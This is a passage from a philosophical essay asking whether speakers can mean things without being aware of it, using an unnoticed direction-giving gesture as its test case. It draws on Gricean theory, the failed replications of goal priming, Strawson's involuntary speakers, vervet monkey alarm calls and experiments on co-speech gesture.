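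A tacit intention to convey "left" would be less peculiar than Conn's, because it would fit with the woman's conscious intention to tell the man the way and she would have no need to deceive herself about it. But this also makes it harder to detect. Conn's remark is odd unless he had some further purpose, whereas the woman might have behaved the same way if she had intended only to give directions and her hand had moved for some other reason.

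Unnsteinsson concludes that Grice's theory still works without transparency, but he doesn't dismiss what speakers say about their own meaning. People usually know something about what they mean, so if a speaker is unaware of having meant something, this is *some* reason to think that she didn't. It isn't proof, just as the general reliability of eyesight doesn't prove that there are no illusions. He adds that other people may sometimes notice part of a speaker's meaning more easily than she does, as in the example where the man was looking at the woman's hand and she wasn't.

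### Communication without complicated thoughts

Even if intentions can be tacit, the ones Grice describes may be too complicated for many speakers to have. According to Dan Sperber, someone who points out some edible roots to a companion intends him to believe that she intends him to believe that they are there. To understand her, the companion needs a thought with four layers. Moore, in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, cites a study in which children of 10 and 11 did only slightly better than chance at keeping track of three layers, and no better than chance with four. Since much younger children obviously communicate, Moore concludes that it must be possible to satisfy Grice's analysis with simpler thoughts.

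Moore imagines a group of early humans, who do not yet have language, looking for roots. One of them finds a promising patch of ground, but a companion some distance away has the digging tool. If she points at the ground while he is looking elsewhere, he won't see it. If she jumps up and down, he may look at her without any idea of what she wants. Her best strategy is to get his attention in a way that makes it clear she wants something from *him*, and then point. Moore calls getting his attention in this way an act of address, and pointing the production of a sign. She points because she intends him to look at the ground, and she addresses the gesture to him because she intends him to recognise what she is after. She can have these two intentions separately, so neither requires the four-layered thought.

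Speakers address each other by, for example, making eye contact or calling someone's name. These are bodily skills, and Moore says that people need scarcely be aware of using them until something goes wrong. He also doesn't require speakers to be able to explain why they acted as they did, which would be too much to ask of apes and infants. It is enough that their beliefs and desires guide their behaviour, so that someone else could reconstruct it as practical reasoning.

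On this account, the woman could easily have intended the man to recognise that she was telling him something. She was addressing him by answering his question, whether or not she thought about it. Whatever she then did to help him, including anything she did with her hand, was plausibly part of addressing him.

Moore's account is less helpful with the content of her message. He says that speakers can address somebody almost without awareness, but he expects them to explicitly entertain what they are conveying. This may not be very demanding, since he adds that they needn't articulate it except by producing the sign. Moore's main examples don't settle whether a person could explicitly entertain "left" just by making a movement she doesn't notice, because his root-gatherer points deliberately and presumably knows that she is pointing.

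### States of the person and states of her language system

Philosophers distinguish personal states, which belong to a person as a whole, from subpersonal ones, which belong only to some part of her mind. A woman's belief that there is a bakery on the corner is a personal state. Her visual system also detects the edges of the building, but it would be odd to say that *she* has an opinion about where they are. If tacit intentions are subpersonal, they don't show what the person meant.

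Harris (2017), in *Speaker Reference and Cognitive Architecture*, develops this worry about intentions to refer with silent words, such as the one that "It's raining" might contain. He readily accepts that people have unconscious intentions, since so much else in the mind is unconscious. His argument against tacit intentions about silent words is roughly this:

1. Some competent speakers are convinced that there are no silent words, and they talk about the weather as well as anybody else.
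2. It is irrational, if not impossible, to intend to do something one believes can't be done. So if these speakers intended to refer with a silent word, they would be irrational, when at most they have made a mistake about linguistics.
3. Most other speakers don't have the concepts they would need in order to form such an intention.
4. A state that is so cut off from a speaker's beliefs and concepts belongs to a language module, and intentions don't belong to modules.

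A module is a specialised part of the mind that exchanges only limited information with the rest. For example, people stumble over the sentence "The old man the boat" (in which "man" is a verb) even when they know a confusing sentence is coming, because the warning doesn't reach the system that works out the grammar. Speakers also have little control over what the module does when they talk. In "Malik promised Kate to turn off the stove", the grammar makes Malik the one who is to turn it off, and the speaker can't decide to make it Kate.

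The argument applies equally to the plural element Q. If a linguist persuaded a speaker that Q does not exist, the speaker would go on talking about geese as before. Unnsteinsson would then have to give up his argument from phonology, but he could keep the example of Conn, who has all the concepts he needs for his insinuation.

"Left" isn't cut off in this way either. The woman has the concept of left and believes that the station is in that direction. If she had known that the road was closed and the man needed to go right, her hand would presumably have moved to the right. The movement therefore depended on her beliefs, but it might not have served any purpose of hers. If her hand was simply following her mental picture of the streets, it would also have changed direction when the picture changed, whether or not she was trying to tell the man anything.

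### What would make the intention her own

To count as the woman's own intention, a tacit state should therefore be connected with her goals as well as her beliefs. One way to test for this connection is to change her goal but not her beliefs about the streets. Suppose she takes the man for a burglar and decides to send him the wrong way, though she still knows that the station is to the left. Sweeping her hand to the right would serve her purpose. But if her hand sweeps to the left while she tells him to go right, the gesture would reveal what she is trying to hide, as a spontaneous frown would. Only the rightward gesture would meet Moore's requirement that beliefs and desires guide the behaviour.

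She might also adjust to her audience. If she reliably says "left" when people can't see her hand, as on the phone, and leaves it out when they can, this suggests that she is using her hand to tell them. She does leave it out in the original example, and competent people don't usually omit the turn when they give directions. But she may have forgotten to mention it, which would explain equally well why she later believed she hadn't yet said left or right.

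Moore suggests looking at what communicators do when communication fails. If nobody saw the sign, they should try harder to get attention, and if somebody misunderstood it, they should try a different one. The woman would call out "No, left!" if the man set off to the right, but she would do this even if she had never moved her hand, because she wants him to reach the station. It would be more informative to see what she does if he looks away during the sweep. If she adds "on the left" only when he has looked away, she is keeping track of what he has taken in, as McDowell would require of somebody who is telling him the way intentionally. If she adds it equally often whether or not he was watching, there is no sign that she was relying on the gesture.

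Finally, when she learns about the gesture, she might endorse it by saying "Yes, I was showing him where to turn", much as the man with the letter supposes that he must have been intending to post it. This would distinguish the sweep from a blush, since someone who blushes may admit that he was embarrassed but is unlikely to say that he was showing people his embarrassment. Still, her answer could be a decision about how to take the gesture, like that of Grice's philosopher, or a plausible guess about herself of the kind Carruthers describes. Endorsement also can't be necessary for a tacit intention, because Conn would indignantly refuse to endorse his. What the woman says afterwards is therefore weaker evidence than what her hand would have done if she had wanted to mislead the man.

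## Views that put habit or signalling in place of a prior intention

So far, the dispute has been about whether a conscious or tacit intention led the woman to move her hand. Two other views do without such an intention. Some psychologists and anthropologists think that people talk mostly out of habit, often without first intending to convey a particular thing. Some philosophers argue that creatures can communicate without having any communicative intentions. These claims are independent. Someone who thinks the woman gestured out of habit may still count the gesture as intentional in a weaker sense, and someone who thinks she communicated "left" to the man without intending to needn't have any view about habit.

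### Whether a definite intention comes before the words

In Levelt's model, a speaker starts from an intention and turns it into a message. Mazzone and Campisi report that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the anthropologist Alessandro Duranti object to this starting point.

Dennett treats talk of intentions as a strategy for explaining behaviour, which he calls the "intentional stance". An observer can use it without supposing that people have a separate item inside them called an intention. One of his main arguments is that it is very hard to say which beliefs and desires lie behind an action, because so many are relevant and each can be phrased in so many ways. If the woman intended something by the sweep of her hand, it could have been that the man should turn left, that the road to the station goes left, or that the station is to the left of the bakery, and nothing about the movement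 shows which. Levelt's account requires a message definite enough to put into words. Mazzone and Campisi ask why, if speakers consciously have such messages, they find it so difficult to say exactly what they intended.

This is a good objection to the idea that speakers have a finished sentence in mind before they speak. It is weaker against intentions in general, because even a vague intention can rule out some interpretations. On any of the three wordings, a man who turned right would have misunderstood her. Sperber and Wilson also allowed for vague intentions when they counted Mary's sniff at the seaside window as full communication.

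Duranti goes further in thinking that either speakers have no conscious communicative intentions, or the ones they have are not what matters. On his view, talk belongs to social routines with their own norms, and what a speaker is doing depends on the routine she has entered. A shop assistant who says "Can I help you?" has offered to help, even if she was thinking about something else. Mazzone and Campisi describe her as having a sort of proxy-intention, which belongs to the routine and which she may never have represented to herself.

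Simon Garrod and Martin Pickering, who study dialogue, add that what one person says limits what the other can say next. A question usually requires an answer, so conversation may make speaking more automatic. On this view, the woman began giving directions because the man had asked for them, without first considering whether she wanted to help.

But a routine determines only what kind of reply to give. "What time is it?" may trigger an answer automatically, but the speaker has to look at a clock to find out that it's twenty past four. Likewise, a habit of answering questions explains why the woman gave directions, and perhaps why she moved her hand as she did, but not why her hand went left. That depended on what she knew about the town, so Levelt's argument from the variety of things people communicate still has some force.

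### How a habit can start without a goal

To explain how routines could produce speech, Mazzone and Campisi borrow a model that Sanne de Wit and Anthony Dickinson developed from research on animals. An animal can think of an outcome it wants and then do what produces it. But if it has responded to the same stimulus in the same way many times, the stimulus can trigger the response directly, so the animal starts to act before assessing whether it currently wants the outcome. De Wit and Dickinson suggest that people may act this way too when doing something routine.

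In an extreme example, researchers electrically stimulated the brains of patients with epilepsy in an area that helps control movement. One patient who received a cigarette during the stimulation lit it and smoked it compulsively, stopping when the stimulation stopped and starting again when it resumed. People don't normally smoke just because they are holding a cigarette, so Mazzone and Campisi conclude that the brain has ready-made routines for handling familiar objects and that something usually keeps these routines in check.

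Mazzone and Campisi also rely on research on priming, much of it begun by the psychologist John Bargh and his colleagues. In a typical experiment, people come across words or images connected with a goal, and then seem to pursue that goal without realising why. Mazzone and Campisi concede that in most of the experiments they cite on automatic responses to goals, the experimenters stated the goals explicitly, so the results don't show that people act without explicit intentions. But they take the results as evidence of how strongly people associate goals with habitual actions, and they cite other studies in which people seem to pick up goals unconsciously from those around them.

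### Goal priming in replication

Many of these results have not held up. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated two experiments that Bargh's group had published in 2001. In one of the originals, people who first solved a word puzzle containing words like "compete", "succeed" and "win" did better on later puzzles than people whose first puzzle contained neutral words. In the replication, participants drew a folded puzzle from a box so the experimenter couldn't know which kind they had. Of the 98 people in the analysis, those who saw the achievement words found slightly fewer words afterwards (17.8 out of 30, against 19.4), though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Bargh's group had also found that a five-minute delay made the effect stronger. Harris and colleagues added this delay in an experiment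 with 66 people and again found no effect.

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 attempts to repeat such experiments as exactly as possible, covering priming effects on thoughts and attitudes as well as behaviour. When the replicating team included one of the original authors, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. When it didn't, none of the 52 attempts succeeded, and the average effect was almost exactly zero. FORRT's *Nonconscious Goal Pursuit in Novel Environments* records another failure, from a 2015 project that tried to replicate 100 findings in psychology.

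Defenders of priming have pointed to meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *Priming Behavior* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, reported a moderate effect on behaviour. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* pooled 43 results on achievement goals and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. But if researchers mostly publish the experiments that worked, a meta-analysis will exaggerate the effect. Dai and colleagues used several statistical corrections for this, but Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that none is perfect. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) criticises defenders for now relying on meta-analysis instead of large new experiments with plans registered in advance.

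Some defenders have also suggested that priming is very sensitive to circumstances that the original researchers might know better how to reproduce. Mac Giolla and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Simons's reply that if an effect appears only when its discoverers run the experiment, and nobody can specify the conditions it needs, it is unclear what anyone has learned from it. The independent replications are better evidence than the meta-analyses, and they make it unwise to rely on goal priming.

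The evidence for simpler kinds of priming is much stronger. For example, many experiments have confirmed that people recognise the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". This shows that one word can make another easier to process, but not that people take up goals without knowing it.

The evidence for habits doesn't depend on priming research. People sometimes drive to work on a day off, which shows that a practised action can intrude on what they meant to do. The woman's case depends even less on priming, because she knew that she was helping the man to find the station and only failed to notice one of the means she used. If goal priming were real, it would support the stronger claim that people can pursue whole goals they never consciously took up.

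### Mazzone and Campisi's double control

On a strict definition, an intention is an explicit representation of a goal that a person forms by deliberating and that then causes the action. Mazzone and Campisi accept that few remarks begin with such an intention. They still want to call most talk intentional, because people control their habits in two ways.

While talking, people keep to what they are doing, shut out distractions and suppress competing responses. They pay closer attention if the task proves difficult. People can exercise this control even if no conscious goal started the action, because they can take charge of something that began automatically. Mazzone and Campisi give the example of Phineas Gage, whose brain injury left him so easily distracted by objects around him that he couldn't carry out his daily duties.

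The other kind of control works over months and years. People rarely ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, but a single decision can affect many later actions. Someone who once thought about the value of learning from experts might look for a ski instructor without deliberating again. Parents, teachers and friends also keep asking for reasons, so most habits have survived some criticism. People can even set up an automatic action on purpose, for example by deciding to tell a colleague some news the next time they meet.

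Mazzone and Campisi therefore call an action intentional if it is directed towards a goal that the person could have consciously adopted, had she considered it, and that she can bring to mind when she needs to control what she is doing. They describe communication as mostly "an intentional activity without intentions". In communication studies, Kathy Kellermann had similarly argued in 1992 that communication is inherently strategic but mainly automatic. On her view, people select what to say in pursuit of their goals and adapt it to constraints such as politeness and efficiency, usually without deliberating.

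The sweep of the woman's hand meets this standard fairly well, because if someone had asked her beforehand whether she wanted to show the man which way to turn, she would have said yes. But meeting the standard isn't enough. Someone who hums while cooking lets his guests know where he is, and might be glad to if he thought about it, but it doesn't follow that he hums *in order* to inform them. Mazzone and Campisi require that the action already be directed towards the goal, and their account of how people control their habits doesn't show whether the woman's gesture was. She also couldn't have used the goal to control her hand unless she had noticed that it was moving.

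Even if the sweep passes, Mazzone and Campisi's account only gets as far as Bratman's did, with "left" conveyed intentionally but not intended.

### Whether anyone can avoid communicating

Communication researchers have argued about a more extreme view. In a 1967 book, Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson wrote that "one cannot not communicate". They argued that whatever people do in each other's presence carries a message. A plane passenger who sits with his eyes closed is communicating that he doesn't want to talk, and his neighbours usually leave him alone. If this is right, the woman communicated "left", but then someone who blushes also communicates his embarrassment.

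Michael Motley attacked the axiom in 1990. According to *On (Not) Observing Behavior Interactionally* (Beach, 1990), he argued that it conflicts with four common assumptions about communication: that it is interactive, that the sender has to encode a message, that people exchange symbols, and that a message can get through more or less accurately. The passenger might be asleep, in which case he hasn't encoded anything. Beavin, by then writing as Janet Bavelas, replied the same year and gave up the idea that all behaviour is communication, as she now thought that some of it only gives people information.

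*When one cannot not communicate* defends a broader view against Motley by taking the receiver's point of view, from which communication can be unintentional and spontaneous and needn't involve symbols. The article lists nine possible types of communication and argues that researchers should care about at least six. Demeter (2012), by contrast, concluded that the axiom is either false or meaningless. This conclusion is understandable because the sleeping passenger is a counterexample in the ordinary sense of "communicate", and if the word covers everything people do, the axiom amounts to saying that people are always doing something.

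Motley didn't think speakers are always conscious of their goals. He might say "Hi" to someone in a corridor without being aware of wanting anything. But if the other person didn't respond, he would probably realise he had been trying to accomplish something, even if he couldn't say exactly what. This looks like a tacit intention that he discovers when it fails.

Beach explains this differently. People expect one greeting to follow another, so anyone would notice if the second were missing. Motley could notice it too without having had any goal when he spoke, and he might then credit himself with one in retrospect. This is a problem for detecting tacit intentions by watching how people react when communication fails, as Moore suggests. A speaker who repeats herself when nobody answers may have been pursuing a goal all along, or she may only be responding to a gap in the routine. It is safer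 to check whether she supplies exactly what her listener missed.

### Strawson's involuntary speakers

Habit theorists still think that speakers have goals in some sense. Galen Strawson (2018), in *Language without communication intention*, argues that a community could have a language without anyone intending to communicate. He imagines beings called the As, who think in English much as people do when a thought occurs to them. Sometimes they involuntarily say their thoughts aloud. One of them says "There are mushrooms at the foot of the hill," and another picks up a basket, goes there, and comes back with mushrooms.

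The As can act intentionally in other ways, but they can't speak at will, and it has never occurred to them that anyone could. Strawson admits that they don't communicate in the full sense. He argues that they still communicate in a narrow sense, because three things are true of them:

1. They regularly learn true things from the sounds that others make.
2. They learn these things because they automatically take the sounds to be words and sentences that they understand.
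3. The one who makes the sounds takes them to mean the same thing.

One might object that if the As never use their words to tell each other anything, it is only a coincidence that they all understand the words in the same way. Strawson replies that their children could learn the language by listening to adults, as human children do. What a word means to a young A would then have the same sort of explanation as what it means to a human teenager. He adds that even if the first generation had been sterile and immortal, and so had no children, it would still be implausible to deny that they had a language.

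His father, P. F. Strawson, had warned in 1969 against a "bogus arithmetic of concepts". People can express beliefs without addressing anyone, but it doesn't follow that one can explain what expressing a belief is without mentioning audiences. In the same way, there are coins that nobody ever spends, but it would be hard to explain what a coin is without mentioning spending. P. F. Strawson granted that this only blocks a simple argument, and that somebody might still give an independent account of expressing a belief. Galen Strawson's story is an attempt to provide one. It depends on what the As understand, and he insists that beings with no experience understand nothing, however well they seem to talk. (Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić have since discussed meaning without intention in chatbots.)

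The woman may have done involuntarily with her hand what the As do with their voices. She was thinking of the road going left, and her hand showed it. Unlike the As, who hear what they say, she didn't notice her gesture. But Strawson treats understanding a language as a disposition, and if she saw a film of herself, she would presumably take the gesture to mean "left", as the man did. Strawson's three conditions are about words, but if they are loosened to cover gestures, she communicated "left" in the narrow sense.

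### Armstrong's vervet monkeys

Armstrong (2021), in *Communication before communicative intentions*, makes a similar case with real animals rather than the imaginary As. He asks what separates communication between minds from the chemical signalling of bacteria. As *Exorcising Grice's ghost* explains, many of Grice's followers hold that intentional communication requires both parties to understand each other's intentions and beliefs. Armstrong rejects any such requirement for what he calls minded communication. He looks for signs that the animals can misrepresent the world and that they control their signals flexibly, in light of what they expect to gain or lose.

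Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. They look up and take cover in a bush when they hear the eagle call, climb a tree at the leopard call, and look at the ground at the snake call. These calls and responses are not simple reflexes, since a monkey that sees a predator calls only if it takes others to be within earshot, and monkeys that have heard false eagle alarms from a particular caller barely look up at that caller's next one. Yet there is no good evidence that vervets can think about what other monkeys think, which they would need to do to have communicative intentions in Grice's sense.

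Armstrong supports this with an argument about evolution. Theorists usually hold that the ability to think about other minds evolved because it helped our ancestors to cooperate, teach or catch cheats. They all assume that our ancestors could already share what was on their minds in some simpler way. The ability can't have spread because it improved communication if there was no communication to improve. Armstrong grants that a solitary species might conceivably have developed the ability in order to examine its own reasoning, but thinks this very unlikely in the human lineage.

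In place of communicative intentions, he proposes what he calls representational coordination. The sender acts partly because of the signal's effect on the receiver's state of mind, and that state of mind helps guide the receiver's response. When communication succeeds, both represent the same part of the world, and neither would do better by changing only its own way of signalling or responding. This account excludes mere symptoms. Someone whose nervous twitches give away that he broke a cup hasn't communicated it, because he doesn't twitch in order to affect what anyone believes.

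Blushing is a borderline case on this account, because it can depend on how a person represents a situation, but people can't control it. The woman's hand, unlike a blush, could have moved in many ways. Her gesture was minded communication if she made it partly because it would inform the man. If she would have made it anyway, it was more like the twitches. Armstrong therefore needs much the same evidence about her hand as someone who believes in tacit intentions, but he doesn't need her to have had any thoughts about the man recognising what she was doing.

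The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* considers the possibility that communication is a family resemblance notion, meaning that its instances overlap in various ways without sharing a defining feature. If so, it might be correct to say that both the monkeys and the woman communicated, but this would tell us little about what she meant.

### How this helps those who require awareness

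Strawson and Armstrong unexpectedly help McGinn and Schiffer, who think that speakers must be aware of what they mean. McGinn and Schiffer had trouble explaining how the woman's gesture led the man to the station, since this didn't seem to be luck. They can now say that the gesture communicated "left" although she didn't mean it, through a simpler and probably much older process than the one by which her words conveyed what she meant.

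This also weakens one reason to believe in tacit intentions. If the only reason to think she had one is that the gesture reliably informed the man, a signal that works like an alarm call would explain this equally well. The case for a tacit intention would have to rest on something that representational coordination can't explain, such as her relying on the man to recognise that she was telling him the way.

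In a note, Armstrong objects to Moore's simpler version of Grice's intentions. He is sympathetic to Moore's reasons, but thinks such an undemanding definition leaves out everything distinctive about Grice's theory. It also leaves no name for the difference between creatures that can think about other minds and those that can't. The disagreement is partly about words, since he and Moore could agree that the woman addressed the man and helped him with her hand, and still disagree about whether to call this a communicative intention.

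### The intentionalist reply

An intentionalist can say that monkeys were never a counterexample to Grice's account, because he was analysing what it is for someone to mean something. Armstrong largely agrees. He allows that human language may require communicative intentions, and that some of Grice's followers may only have been talking about humans. He also accepts that such intentions can be tacit. The vervets lack them because, as far as anyone knows, they can't have them. The woman can have them, and she was using that ability to answer the man's question when her hand moved. The monkeys' case shows only that "left" could have reached him without her intending it.

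The intentionalist can add that the man understood "Turn at the bakery" and the gesture together, as a single instruction. Explaining both by one intention to tell him the way, as McDowell's account suggests, would be simpler than explaining her words and her gesture separately. This consideration is reasonable but not strong, because people often combine information from different sources. If she had sounded unsure, for example, the man might have asked somebody else as well, even though her tone needn't have been part of what she was telling him.

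Limiting the theory to human speakers doesn't remove every difficulty. Pavese and Radulescu, in *Meaning without Gricean Intentions*, describe a thief in a city where priests and citizens speak different languages, and nobody is allowed to know both. The thief is a citizen who has secretly learned the priests' language. Lost in the dark and looking for the underground, he meets a stranger who could be a priest or a citizen. He knows a string of sounds that means "Where is the access to the library?" in the priests' language and "In what direction is the chapel?" in the citizens' language. Both buildings are near the underground, so he utters it. If the stranger is a priest, the thief seems to have asked about the library. Yet he didn't intend to ask about the library in particular, and he didn't want the stranger to recognise what he was really doing.

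The case is modelled on Bratman's two video games. An intentionalist could answer that the thief had a conditional intention to ask about the library *if* the stranger was a priest. Pavese and Radulescu reply that the stranger would then attribute to the thief an unconditional intention to ask about the library, which the thief didn't have. The intentionalist would have to replace Grice's requirement that the audience *recognise* the speaker's intention with a requirement that they attribute a suitable one, even if they are slightly wrong.

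The thief planned everything and knew what he was doing, so his case doesn't support the view that people can mean things unawares. It does suggest that speakers can mean something more specific than anything they intended. If so, the woman might have meant "left" by intending only to show the man whichever way was correct. But the thief knew he was using those sounds to ask his question, while the woman didn't know she was using her hand.

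## Gestures made while speaking as a test case

The evidence about the woman's hand has so far been imaginary, but psychologists have filmed thousands of real gestures, many made by people describing routes, shapes and cartoons. A few of these experiments come close to the tests for a tacit intention described earlier.

A co-speech gesture is a hand movement that someone makes while speaking and that fits the content or rhythm of the speech. Such gestures suit the question because people seldom plan them or remember them afterwards. Jack Wilson, in *Pragmatics, Utterance Meaning, and Representational Gesture* (2024), quotes the linguist Tim Wharton's remark that speakers are "either unaware or, at best, only marginally aware" of their gestures. (Jack Wilson is a different linguist from Deirdre Wilson, Sperber's co-author.)

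Yet gestures often carry content that the words lack. The psychologist David McNeill recorded a speaker who said "She chases him out again" while swinging a hand as if it held an umbrella, which the sentence doesn't mention. Cohen, Beattie and Shovelton, whom Wilson cites, found that 81.8% of the gestures they analysed had at least one feature of meaning missing from the speech. Listeners take in such information without much noticing where it came from, and often can't say later whether they heard or saw it.

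Melinger and Levelt (2004) point out in *Gesture and the communicative intention of the speaker* that the gesture depicting the umbrella also showed how fast it moved, how the character held it and at what angle. If depicting the umbrella is enough to show that the speaker meant to convey it, there is no obvious reason to deny that the speaker also meant to convey these details.

Three claims about gestures need separate evidence. A gesture informs if somebody learns something from it. This is a fact about the listener, and a footprint can inform in the same way. Speakers adjust their gestures to an audience if they gesture differently depending on what the other person can see or already knows. This falls short of intending to convey anything, since vervet monkeys also adjust their alarm calls to who is within earshot. To intend a gesture to convey something, a speaker must make it at least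 partly for that purpose. The best sign of this is that she relies on the gesture, for instance by leaving out of her speech what her hand has shown.

### Foreground and background gestures

Researchers disagree about whether people intend their gestures, partly because they have studied different gestures. In *Foreground gesture, background gesture* (2017), the cognitive scientist Kensy Cooperrider describes two "cultures" in the field. Researchers in the first, which goes back to McNeill, value gestures for revealing thoughts that a speaker's words don't. Those in the second culture study conversation and think people design their words and gestures together for the listener.

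Cooperrider thinks that each culture is right about the gestures it has concentrated on. A speaker designs the details of a foreground gesture to communicate a critical part of the message. For example, an angler might hold his hands apart as he says "It was this big", a sentence that would be useless without the gesture. Background gestures lack this sort of design. Foreground gestures often come with words like "this" or "here", or with no words at all. Speakers also tend to look at them and put visible effort into them.

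The sweep in the directions example doesn't fit either category well. It carried a critical part of the message, as a foreground gesture does, but it had the outward marks of a background gesture, because the woman didn't say "this way" and almost certainly didn't look at her hand, since she never noticed it moving. If the distinction depends on what the speaker designed, we can't classify the sweep only by what it contributed to the message.

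### Where gestures come from

Several accounts of how people produce gestures start from Levelt's model, in which a speaker first forms a message and then puts it into words. They disagree about where in this process gestures arise.

According to the psychologist Robert Krauss, gestures mainly help speakers find words. Suppose a speaker can't quite retrieve the word "climb" but still has the spatial features of climbing in working memory. On Krauss's model, the system that monitors her speech detects the trouble and triggers a hand movement based on those features. The movement helps her retrieve the word, and the gesture stops once she has said it. Since the gesture bypasses the stage at which she forms her message, it isn't part of what she intends to convey. A listener can still learn from it, so the psychologist Jan Peter de Ruiter says that, on such models, gesture is a window onto the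 speaker's thinking.

De Ruiter's own sketch model brings gesture in much earlier. The speaker starts with a single communicative intention and produces from it a message, which becomes speech, and a spatial sketch, which becomes gesture. He compares the result to a postcard, where the sender chooses both the picture and the writing. A speaker could then say "turn at the bakery" while gesturing left, and would have intended to communicate both in the same sense.

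But de Ruiter adopted Levelt's notion of a communicative intention, which, as Wilson notes, is a conscious aim to convey some information. It doesn't include the speaker's wish that her audience recognise this aim, so in the terms used here it is closer to an informative intention. It also makes the sketch model harder to use in defence of tacit intentions, because Levelt thought that people form their messages with some awareness. If the sketch comes from the same source, a speaker should have some awareness of what her gesture is for.

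McNeill holds that speech and gesture grow out of a single unit of thought that is part image and part language. Speech presents this thought word by word, while a gesture presents it as a whole, and the parts of the movement get their meaning from that whole. Wilson gives the example of a man speaking Mehri, a language of southern Arabia, who was explaining that he likes to sit on the upper deck of the bus. His verb meant only "go up", but his hand followed the route, bending one way and then the other before it levelled off. On McNeill's view, the man was thinking of the climb and the thought came out in both speech and gesture. He didn't decide to show the bends because his words had left them out. This explains how a gesture can closely match a speaker's meaning without being separately planned, but it leaves open whether the man intended his listener to learn about the bends.

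Krauss's model has some support, since people speak more fluently when they are free to gesture. However, an experiment by Alibali, Kita and Young, which Wilson cites, found that how often people gestured depended on the complexity of the task, not on how hard the words were to find. Gestures also follow the grammar of the sentence. English speakers who say that a ball "rolled down the hill" tend to make one gesture for the rolling and the descent, but they make two if they describe them separately. Speakers of languages that regularly separate the two also make two gestures. If gesturing were a device for retrieving single words, the grammar of the sentence shouldn't affect it.

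De Ruiter's model did no better when he and two colleagues tested it. If a speaker divides her message between speech and gesture, she should gesture more when speaking gets difficult. In the experiment, pairs of people looked at a wall of abstract figures, and one person had to direct the other to a particular figure. Some figures were much harder to describe than others, and some came up repeatedly. Speakers made no more gestures per 100 words for the difficult figures, and no fewer for the repeated ones. The second result is less damaging than it looks, because speakers also used fewer words for repeated figures, so the number of gestures fell too. De Ruiter later revised the model so that gestures mostly repeat what the words express. He kept the idea that a single intention produces both speech and gesture, but treated gestures that supply information missing from the words as exceptions.

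Even if gestures help speakers think or find words, they could also be intended for listeners. Wilson points out that talking aloud to oneself has benefits too, but nobody concludes from this that people don't speak to communicate.

### Speaking to people who can't see

If people gesture to show things to their listeners, they should do it less when the listener can't see them. Alibali, Heath and Myers (2001), in *Effects of Visibility between Speaker and Listener on Gesture Production*, had 16 students watch a Tweety and Sylvester cartoon and retell it to another student. They told half of it face to face and half with a screen between them, while a hidden camera filmed their hands. The speakers made 14.8 representational gestures (ones that depicted something in the story) per minute face to face and 8.4 with the screen. Fifteen of the 16 made more of these gestures per minute when the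 listener could see them, and the other showed little difference. Beats, which are rhythmic movements that depict nothing, fell from 7.4 per minute to 5.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that speakers adjust their gestures to an audience. If seeing a face had merely made them livelier, the beats should have increased about as much as the gestures that depict things. The speakers also didn't have much more to say when they were visible, since they used slightly fewer words per episode. But it isn't strong evidence that they intended particular gestures to convey particular things. Someone who has spent years talking to people who can see her may gesture more around them out of habit. The speakers also gestured often, 8.4 times a minute, when their audience couldn't see them.

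Janet Bavelas, who had earlier given up the idea that all behaviour is communication, suspected that putting a listener behind a screen might make them a poor partner in conversation as well as hiding them from view. To separate these two effects, she and her colleagues ran an experiment with fifty psychology students, described in Improbable Research's *Gesturing on the ‘phone* (2010). Ten pairs discussed a picture of an elaborate eighteenth-century dress face to face, ten pairs discussed it by telephone, and the other ten students described it alone to a tape recorder. Bavelas (2009), in *What’s Unique About Dialogue?*, reports that speakers gestured at a higher rate in both kinds of conversation than alone. The rates on the telephone and face to face did not differ reliably.

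The gestures themselves did differ. On the telephone they were shorter and mostly one-handed, and the people talking to a tape recorder made gestures that the researchers called "tiny and strange". Speakers whose partners could see them used their hands to convey more about the shape of the skirt. Bavelas suggests that gesturing, like quoting people's words and making faces, is a way of demonstrating something instead of describing it, and that people hold back from demonstrating when they have no audience.

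Alibali and colleagues found that how often people gesture depends on whether the speaker and listener can see each other, but Bavelas found that it doesn't. Bavelas and a colleague later reviewed 14 experiments of this kind, of which seven found an effect and seven didn't. In all seven that found an effect, the researchers had restricted what the listener could do, for example by using an assistant as the listener or, as Alibali and colleagues did, by telling the listener not to ask questions. In the other seven, both people could talk freely. Silent listeners nod and smile, so putting a screen in front of one may remove nearly all the feedback the speaker gets, much as if they were talking to a tape recorder.

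This makes it risky to infer an intention just because somebody gestured. A person on the telephone knows that her hands are invisible, so she could not rationally intend the listener to learn from them. If she gestures as often on the telephone as face to face, something other than that intention can produce gestures. The changes in form are better evidence, because speakers seem to make their gestures more informative when someone will see them. But these changes are still evidence of adjustment, and showing that the speaker was counting on the listener to look would take further evidence.

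Jana Iverson and Susan Goldin-Meadow gave reasoning problems to 12 children and teenagers who had been blind from birth, and so had never seen a gesture, and to 12 sighted ones of similar ages. All the blind participants gestured, about as often as the sighted ones and with the same range of movements. For instance, both groups tilted a curved hand in the air to explain that someone had poured water into a different container. Iverson and Goldin-Meadow then tested four more blind children, aged five to eight, who also gestured even though they had been told that the experimenter was blind.

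So people can gesture without having learned to by watching others, and without a listener who could benefit. The last group was very small, but even one child who gestures to a blind listener shows that it happens. The children could have been trying to inform the experimenter if they had forgotten or misunderstood what they had been told, but it seems more likely that moving their hands was simply part of explaining. The finding isn't evidence about what speakers intend when someone is watching, just as the fact that people swear at computers isn't evidence about whether they intend to offend when they swear at somebody.

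### Leaving things for the hands to say

Melinger and Levelt looked for evidence that speakers rely on their gestures. In ordinary conversation, nobody knows exactly what a speaker set out to convey, so nobody can tell whether her words left part of it out. Melinger and Levelt therefore decided in advance what speakers should convey. They asked 30 Dutch speakers to describe pictures of coloured circles joined by lines, and told them to mention the colour of each circle and the direction from one to the next. If a speaker's words left out a direction, they left out something she was supposed to convey. Each speaker described 16 pictures to a person across the table, who was secretly working with the experimenters and pretended to need the information to answer questions. A low barrier hid the picture but not the speaker's hands.

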